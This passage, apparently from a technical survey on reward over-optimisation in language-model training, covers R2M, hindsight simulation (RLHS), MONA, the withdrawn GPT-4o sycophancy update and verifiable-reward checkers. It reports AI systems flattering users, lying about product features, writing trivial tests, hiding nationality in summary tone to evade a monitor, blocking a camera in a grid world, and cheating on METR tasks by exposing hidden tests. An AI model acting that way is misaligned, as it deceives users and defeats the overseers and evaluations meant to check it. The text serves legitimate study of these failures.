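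For each prompt, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring from the policy's latest group of responses and trains the reward model to give the first a higher score. A second loss term spreads out the scores within the group, because they tend to become nearly equal late in training.

The table compares R2M with other ways of using the reward model. All use RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The instruction results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

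| Method | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states, no updates | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states helped once the reward model had learned to use them. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

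R2M is nevertheless a doubtful remedy for over-optimisation, because the reward model labels its own training data. If a hack has the highest score in its group, the update raises that score further. Updating the scoring layer this way but without the hidden states produced worse summaries than leaving the reward model fixed. The accuracy test used pairs from an existing dataset, so it does not show that the reward model stayed accurate on the optimised policy's own responses. Higher reward during training does not show this either, because the method is designed to widen differences in reward. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) gives another reason for caution, because when researchers trained policies directly on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, drawing more responses per prompt did not reliably help and sometimes made results worse.

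### What new labels cost and what they miss

Human labels are expensive. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of labelling, and Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). As Meta's models improved, labellers judged many more pairs to be nearly equal, and such pairs need more votes to label reliably. If raters prefer the better response 90% of the time, a majority of three votes identifies it 97% of the time. If they prefer it 60% of the time, reaching even 95% takes about 65 votes. Mistakes on close pairs do less harm, but each new batch still brings less improvement.

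More labels also cannot correct the labellers' own mistakes. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry training scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher, and further rounds of labelling only make this estimate more precise. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers in detail and checked their judgements. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

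AI labellers cost less than human ones, but a model trained on their labels also learns their mistakes. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while human judges confirmed 83%. Relying on Llama 405B for new labels would have left most of Llama-Nemotron's errors on these attacks uncorrected.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that as the policy and its evaluator change together, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. For example, a reward model that underrates an excellent style of answer trains a policy that never uses it, so raters never see the examples that could correct the mistake. The reward model may then be accurate on everything the policy produces, so retraining will barely change it.

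The loop may not converge. Wolf and colleagues note that the known guarantee of convergence requires a small change in the reward model to cause only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have scores of 1.1 and 1.0. At β = 0.1, the policy produces the first 73% of the time. Lowering the first response's score by 0.2 reduces that to 27%.

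Engineers can detect some of this drift by keeping a separate set of judgements that they never use for training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare their policies directly, and the results did not match the reward models' predictions.

### When new labels are worth more than a tighter budget

In the three-response example, a KL penalty alone raised true reward to at most about 0.40. If new labels correct the hack's score from 5 to −2, true reward is 0.76 at β = 0.5 and almost 1 at β = 0.1. The policy at β = 0.1 is about 1.2 nats from the reference, and optimising the uncorrected score to that distance gave a true reward of zero.

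New labels therefore help more when raters can recognise the fault, the policy produces it often enough to appear in a batch, and the improvement engineers want lies outside a safe budget. They are especially useful against faults the reference policy already has, since a tighter budget does little about those. If the reference policy produced the bad response one time in ten, about 180 of every thousand pairs sampled from it would be useful because they contain exactly one bad response.

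Aouad and colleagues' law, in which the useful budget grows only slowly with more comparisons, may not apply to this loop. The law assumes that engineers choose pairs without knowing the rewards, whereas the loop chooses responses that the latest reward model favours.

A tighter budget is better when raters would be fooled or when the fault is rare but disastrous. If the policy causes a disaster once in a million responses, a million random pairs would include only about two that show it. A budget also helps between batches, when the policy is training against a reward model with errors that nobody has labelled yet. To decide whether to collect another batch, engineers can label a small sample of current responses, retrain the reward model on part of it and compare the old and new models on the rest. If the new model is clearly more accurate, further labels should help. If both models agree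 with the raters but experts do not, the raters first need better instructions or more expertise.

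## Short-term feedback: judging later outcomes or shortening the planning horizon

New comparisons correct a reward model only if raters can tell good responses from bad ones. Often they can't, because a response's value depends mainly on what happens after they judge it. Engineers can either show raters the consequences before asking for a judgement, or train the policy to ignore later rewards so that it gains nothing from a plan that would mislead later judgements. An update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 illustrates the problem.

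### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later. The updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

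OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if no individual signal changes. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by 0.6 − w, so training favours the candid answer at w = 0.5 and the flattering one at w = 0.7.

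OpenAI's pre-release checks had much the same weakness as the training signal. Its small user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people immediately would do well in it. Standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

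The case is good evidence that short-term metrics can hide a fault, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that differed only in the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

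OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on what users learn in the meantime. They may find out that advice was bad after following it, but they may still enjoy flattery a year later.

### Why immediate ratings reward false claims

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where people do find out. In its main task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a shop's chatbot which of three options has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, it is the lowest price of any option that has the feature, divided by the price paid.

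Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer buys it, expecting a utility of 1 but getting −1. A rating at the end of the conversation can reflect only the expected utility, so the false claim gets a higher rating than the truth.

The general argument concerns what the chatbot's words can change. Let s be the true state of the world, such as the specifications of the televisions, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility of a customer who acts on z when the world is in state s. The two kinds of feedback estimate

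foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z),

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a model of the world, P(s).

The conversation changes z. In the foresight value, this affects both what the customer does and what the customer expects to happen. In the hindsight value, it affects only what the customer does, so the chatbot can raise the value only by leading the customer to a better decision.

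### Simulating the consequences

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some would harm people. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model plays a customer who talks to two shops' chatbots and then decides what to buy. A world model, which is also a language model, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. The simulated customer then says which shop gave better service, and the researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons using either PPO or DPO.

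The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. If the world model wrongly simulates a television as having 8K resolution, the chatbot may learn to recommend it, but the chatbot can't make this error more common by lying. This holds only if engineers leave the conversation, and therefore the chatbot's claims, out of the world model's prompt.

Liang and colleagues also prove how far into the future the feedback has to reach. If raters see N steps of consequences, the difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

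γ^(N+1)·(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. The theorem covers only consequences that come too late to be shown, and assumes that the ones raters do see are accurate.

The main experiments trained chatbots based on Llama-2-7B with 10,000 comparisons per task. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers and usually served as the world model. With partial hindsight, the customer received only limited information about the outcome. The table gives average results for the shopping task, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

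| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model simulating outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, because no other outcome has a negative utility. Yet these customers gave almost perfect ratings. During training with immediate feedback, ratings rose steadily as true utility fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Immediate feedback also did more harm with PPO than with DPO. Simulating outcomes with the much smaller chatbot model lost only a little of the benefit, which supports the claim that the simulation need not be perfect.

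The chatbots trained only on shopping conversations also behaved differently on other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises false answers, a Llama-3-8B model scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight. Its score on a standard measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate feedback and 0.667 with hindsight.

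### The human study

Simulated customers might not behave like real ones, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to test two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained with each kind of feedback. Each person was given one shopping scenario, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which measured regret.

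| Training feedback | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. First ratings were correlated with true utility for the honest chatbot, which was trained on hindsight, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate feedback. Training on hindsight therefore also made immediate ratings more informative.

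These differences are large, but the task suits the method unusually well. Whether the purchase was good depends on a single fact, which the participants learned within minutes. Career or medical advice may take years to judge, and even then the outcome may depend mostly on things other than the advice. The participants also didn't spend their own money. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 74%.

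With hindsight feedback, a chatbot can also still deceive customers about things they never learn. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, option B had them and cost $770, and option C's specifications didn't mention them. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said A was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and was satisfied, since the racks were adjustable, and never found out that B would have saved $180. Oracle hindsight, which gives the rater full information about the outcome, would expose the deception, but it requires a simulator that can also work out what would have happened after other choices.

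### Surrogates for long-term value

Recommender systems serve so many people that engineers can measure real long-term outcomes instead of simulating them, but those outcomes take time to arrive. A music or podcast service that cares about listening over the next two months can't wait two months to learn from each recommendation, so it often trains on a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later one. Medical researchers do the same when they measure cholesterol instead of heart disease.

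Let A be the recommendation, S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. Engineers use past records to estimate the average Y for each value of S, then choose recommendations by the Y that their surrogates predict. This is valid if

E[Y | S, A] = E[Y | S],

meaning that once we know the surrogate, knowing which item the system recommended tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. The item's whole effect must show up in the surrogate.

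Suppose that, across a podcast service's past shows, new listeners who returned on the second day listened on 12 of the next 60 days, and those who didn't return listened on 2. The service uses second-day returns to compare a five-part serial with a weekly comedy.

| Show | Return on day two | Days of listening if they return | Days if they don't | Surrogate's prediction | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
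| Serial | 40% | 5 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Comedy | 30% | 14 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

The surrogate, second-day returns, is higher for the serial, although the comedy leads to three times as much listening. Serial listeners return quickly and soon run out of episodes, while many comedy listeners come back only when a new episode comes out. The show affects later listening in ways that second-day returns don't capture.

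Optimisation itself can also make the assumption fail. If the service sends comedy listeners a reminder on the second day and half of them return, the surrogate's prediction rises from 5 to 7 days. But people who returned only because of the reminder may never listen again. This is the causal Goodhart effect, and it can occur even if the surrogate worked well in past records.

### Learning before the outcome arrives

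*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Spotify uses to avoid relying on one early measurement. The method aims to increase the number of days a person listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. Waiting for complete results on a new show would mean two months of uninformed recommendations, so the method updates its estimate of this number each day as more listening data arrives.

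The method learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. Suppose that early listening and 60-day listening have a correlation of 0.8 across past shows, both are roughly normally distributed, and a new show's early listening is one standard deviation above average. If many people have tried the show, its 60-day listening should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average, with a remaining uncertainty of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 standard deviations. The method accounts for this uncertainty and reduces it as more days of data arrive, whereas a method that assumed a perfect surrogate would ignore it.

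The system then chooses shows by Thompson sampling. For each show, it draws one random value from its current probability distribution for the show's value, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain value therefore still gets some recommendations, and a disappointing first week doesn't rule it out permanently.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations that drew on 8.77 million records of real listeners. With 200 shows to choose from, their method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system that received every 60-day outcome immediately. A system that waited for complete outcomes did badly until day 60 and then improved. One that used only second-day returns kept making poor recommendations, because more data only improved its estimates of the wrong goal. When one new show replaced an old one every day, the method lost less than half as much listening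 as either alternative. Waiting was then no better than using second-day returns, because each show left before its results could help.

Most of the benefit came from the records of older shows. Without them, the method did about as badly as waiting 60 days. The method may therefore misjudge a new show whose audience behaves unlike any earlier one. This is a milder form of the problem with surrogates.

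Spotify then tested part of the method in a two-month trial with hundreds of millions of users. The trial used the daily estimates only to rank podcasts on a part of the home page that helps users discover new shows, without Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration. The ranking combined the chance that a user would try a show with the predicted number of days they would return to it. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements, and Spotify adopted this ranking method in several parts of its app. The trial compared systems with and without daily updates, so it mainly tested the value of learning sooner. In earlier Spotify trials, optimising for 60-day listening increased engagement, which is evidence for using long-term goals.

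Sixty days of listening is still a proxy. It measures habits better than a click does, but listeners may wish they didn't have some of those habits. Optimising a longer-term metric can reward compulsive use more strongly than optimising clicks, because compulsive users keep coming back.

### Removing the reward for long plans

When a policy acts over many steps, rewarding it for later results also creates a new danger, because training reinforces any sequence of actions that makes those results look good, including interfering with how people measure them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes shortening the planning horizon instead.

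Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions to earn a high return, and no single one is enough. An overseer may find multi-step hacks much harder to notice, because each action can look harmless.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy in state s chooses the action a that maximises

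r(s, a) + E[sum of discounted later rewards].

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), replaces this with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing its results. Engineers deliberately set the discount factor to zero, so training uses only the rewards for the current step. A low discount factor was a fault when it made a policy neglect outcomes that people wanted, but here the overseer's approval takes later outcomes into account.

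In this example, a policy writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, and this check counts for a tenth as much as passing the tests. The numbers below are illustrative.

| First action | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total | Score on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
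| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they make the second reward easy to earn. Under MONA, the first action earns 0.1 either way, so training doesn't push the policy towards either trivial or varied tests. But if the overseer approves of variety even slightly, say by giving varied tests 0.12, MONA favours them. Ordinary training would still favour trivial tests unless the difference in approval exceeded 0.3. Supervision that is far too weak for ordinary training can therefore be enough under MONA.

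MONA can also do better than imitating an expert. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the policy picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy that does this at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert. The guarantee applies to the measured reward, so its value depends on how good the reward and the approval are.

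### Three experiments

The first experiment used the task in the example, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the policy. To leave room for improvement, the prompt described the model as a bad programmer and instructed it to write an incorrect solution. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward affected training on the tests.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the policy wrote trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose input was already sorted, then a program that returned the list unchanged. Because of a small penalty on length, this earned slightly more reward than actually sorting. Later it usually wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA policy learned to program better and did better on hidden tests, though it earned a lower measured reward.

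In the second experiment, the policy summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The policy was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that alluded to it. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The policy received a reward of 1 for making that decision and −1 otherwise, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

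The MONA policy reached a reward of about 0.4. The policy from ordinary training earned more, and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. That policy had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decisions on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary policy's reward fell sharply, while the MONA policy's barely changed.

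The result shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the policy to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the policy still used tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

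The third experiment tested longer plans in a small grid world with two boxes. A policy earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but a policy could get both in by first blocking the camera with one of them. With accurate approval, policies that optimised one step ahead behaved as intended, and those that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, policies had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, but some horizons were still long enough to do it well and too short to learn to block the camera.

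The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training removed this behaviour, so MONA does not work only by failing to discover hacks. However, they calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. The grid world experiment therefore tests the policy's incentives, not whether a real overseer could provide such good guidance.

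### Approval based on results brings the hack back

Trying to improve the approval by checking what each action leads to can bring back reward hacking, even when the policy optimises only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a separate, frozen model and using the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The policy learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

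Approval must therefore depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on how well it turns out. Making overseers more expert may weaken this condition without anyone noticing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that estimates the reward each summary will lead to. Traders who spotted the hidden code would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the code without understanding it. A network trained to predict outcomes could cause the same problem.

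### What a short horizon costs

The main drawback of MONA is that it rules out good plans that the overseer can't foresee. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. In Go this would only do harm, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is flawed, a surprising plan may be either a brilliant idea or a hack, and MONA discourages both.

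MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the policy could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues list sycophancy as another example, since a flattering response earns its rating immediately. The policy also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its current action is good.

Engineers must also decide what counts as a step. A step as long as an afternoon's work may contain an entire hack, but an overseer can't judge the purpose of a single line of code. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Engineers can also make training account for the next few steps, which usually improves performance but allows hacks of about that length.

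The evidence with language models comes from tasks of only two steps. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for then-current systems, because they considered the potential harm too limited to justify the loss in performance. They wanted to study the trade-off before more capable systems made it urgent.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The two remedies conflict because hindsight feedback uses the later outcomes that MONA keeps out of training. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that, for future systems more capable than people, it would be safer to use foresight and address single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

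For current systems, the choice between judging later outcomes and shortening the planning horizon depends mainly on whether the policy can influence how people measure the outcome. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution by lying about it, so the outcome reliably corrects the customer's first impression. MONA wouldn't prevent this lie, because the lie earns its reward in a single response. Judging later outcomes also suits recommendations, as long as the service measures later behaviour directly and the system can't raise the measurement without benefiting the user.

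In the programming task, by contrast, the policy wrote the tests that determined the outcome. Showing a rater that the program had passed every test would only reinforce the hack, so shortening the horizon is the better remedy. If engineers have hidden tests that the policy can't affect, they can train on those results instead and keep the benefit of longer plans. An occupancy penalty could also discourage the hack, but only if the hack leads to situations that the reference policy rarely reaches.

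The GPT-4o update probably involved more than one kind of fault. If flattery leads someone to make an impulsive decision they regret, feedback collected a few weeks later could teach the model to stop flattering. But a person who still believes a delusion that the model endorsed will give the same thumbs-up later. MONA wouldn't help either, because each flattering response is rewarded immediately. Correcting this second kind of fault requires a judge other than the user, such as the expert testers whose doubts OpenAI set aside.

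## Rewards computed by tests and checkers

For many tasks a program, rather than a person, can decide whether a response is right, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. Engineers call this a verifiable reward, and call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such programs and report that most open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, now rely on RLVR.

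The checker scores each response 1 or 0, and an algorithm such as GRPO trains the policy on these scores. This setup needs no reward model, so there are no human comparisons to collect and no learned score that becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Many engineers concluded that they no longer needed the KL penalty either.

### Why many recipes dropped the KL penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual argument for removing the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, but a rule that compares answers stays accurate outside that region. They therefore set β, the penalty's coefficient, to zero, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training long reasoning, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns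 to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists six projects that left out the divergence penalty and two that kept it. Both groups got good results. One of the six, Skywork-OR1, tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty reduced the policy's divergence to almost zero, and the model's scores on a mathematics competition levelled off. By the end of 2025, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, described leaving the penalty out as common practice and reported that doing so did not lead to over-optimisation or instability.

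Other projects had worse results without the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without it easily collapsed, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty scored higher on a visual reasoning test for most of training, but then declined. The penalised model kept improving on that test and did better on general benchmarks throughout. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. These results mostly concern stability and forgetting, so they don't settle whether the penalty protects against reward hacking.

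The argument from accuracy is incomplete because the policy can still shift towards outputs that the checker scores wrongly, even though the checker does not gain new flaws as the policy changes.

A reward of 0 or 1 removes one danger, since no hack can score higher than a correct solution. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to the rejected ones. Hacks therefore make up the same share of accepted responses as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy solves an easy problem half the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 1% of the time. Hacks are then about 2% of accepted responses. If it solves a hard problem only 1% of the time and hacks it equally often, hacks are half of the accepted responses.

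Without the penalty, solving the problem and hacking it score equally under the objective, so whichever training happens to reinforce early can become dominant. A trick that works on many problems has a further advantage, not included in this calculation, because the network uses the same weights for every problem and each success with the trick makes the policy more likely to use it on the others.

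### Which checker errors do harm

Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong response and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these errors are random, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so the checker's errors affect training only through J, the rate at which it accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A checker that accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7, which weakens the learning signal but does not reverse it. Training favours wrong responses only if J is negative. Similarly, in the opening example of a noisy proxy, the best-scoring option was still the best choice despite independent noise.

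In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. The formula does not fully explain such results, however, because a Llama model collapsed when they flipped only 30%.

Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. In a controlled study, Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much better a response with the trigger scored, multiplied by how often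 the policy produced the trigger at the start of training.

These results help to reconcile two accounts that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds in the literature, that RLVR is robust to checker errors and that it amplifies them. Studies of random errors tend to support the first, and studies of errors that a policy can learn to trigger support the second. A low error rate on a fixed set of responses is therefore weak reassurance, because wrong responses that the checker accepts may be rare in that set but become common during training.

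### Answers that pass without solving the task

Programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting correct responses written in an unexpected form. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, an automated attacker making repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

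Weak tests do not always lead to reward hacking. In one run, tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to make the mistakes that the tests missed.

Format rewards are easier to exploit, because every response has a format. In the visual-spatial experiments, engineers asked the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The model sometimes left the section empty, which still met the format requirement. The engineers then rewarded length, and the model added more empty sections to some responses.

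A language model used as the checker may approve responses that contain no answer. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a single character or a stock opening to an argument, while GPT-4o approved 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 approved 6.0%. One policy trained against such a checker eventually wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

Even a formal proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the given statement, not that the statement expresses the problem people had in mind.

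### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker that runs its test perfectly but tests for the wrong thing. Each puzzle describes several trains and says which of them travel east. The model must find a short general rule, such as that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The checker tests only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for every listed train, so a bare list of the eastbound trains also passes.

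To detect such lists, the researchers checked each answer again after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions "train0" fails. They ran 1,000 puzzles per model and counted the answers that passed the original check but failed the second.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
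| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 each |

Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder puzzles, as one would expect if hacks compete with honest solutions that have become rare. Some answers listed the trains, while others phrased the list as a rule.

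Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The table only partly supports this. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so their classification is a presumption, and Olmo 3 had such training but took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1 is more informative because it had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts. These shortcuts also weaken the claim in *Olmo 3* that training without a KL penalty caused no over-optimisation, although nobody has shown that a penalty would have prevented them.

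A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. In the run with the original checker, the original score and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each checker, but the checker was the only difference between the runs.

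### An evaluation with three different results

Hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

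| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves several of the longest tasks with no data, which explains the very wide interval. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating.

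The evaluation did not examine how OpenAI trained the model, so it cannot show that verifiable rewards taught the model to cheat. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the cheating rate. The evaluation does show that passing a test is weak evidence that a model solved the task when the model looks for weaknesses in the test. If the same model were trained on these tasks with the same tests as its reward, it would be rewarded for every successful exploit as if it had solved the task.

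### Gradient regularisation

Engineers who have dropped the KL penalty may still want to restrain the policy. Ackermann and colleagues, whose experiments with resetting the reference policy came up earlier, propose a method that needs no reference policy. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy would lose much of the reward.

A sharp peak in a proxy reward is probably a mistake. Two responses that mean almost the same thing should have similar true rewards, so a proxy that scores one far above the other must be wrong about at least one of them. One example is a judge that gives a wrong answer top marks because it contains unusual brackets.

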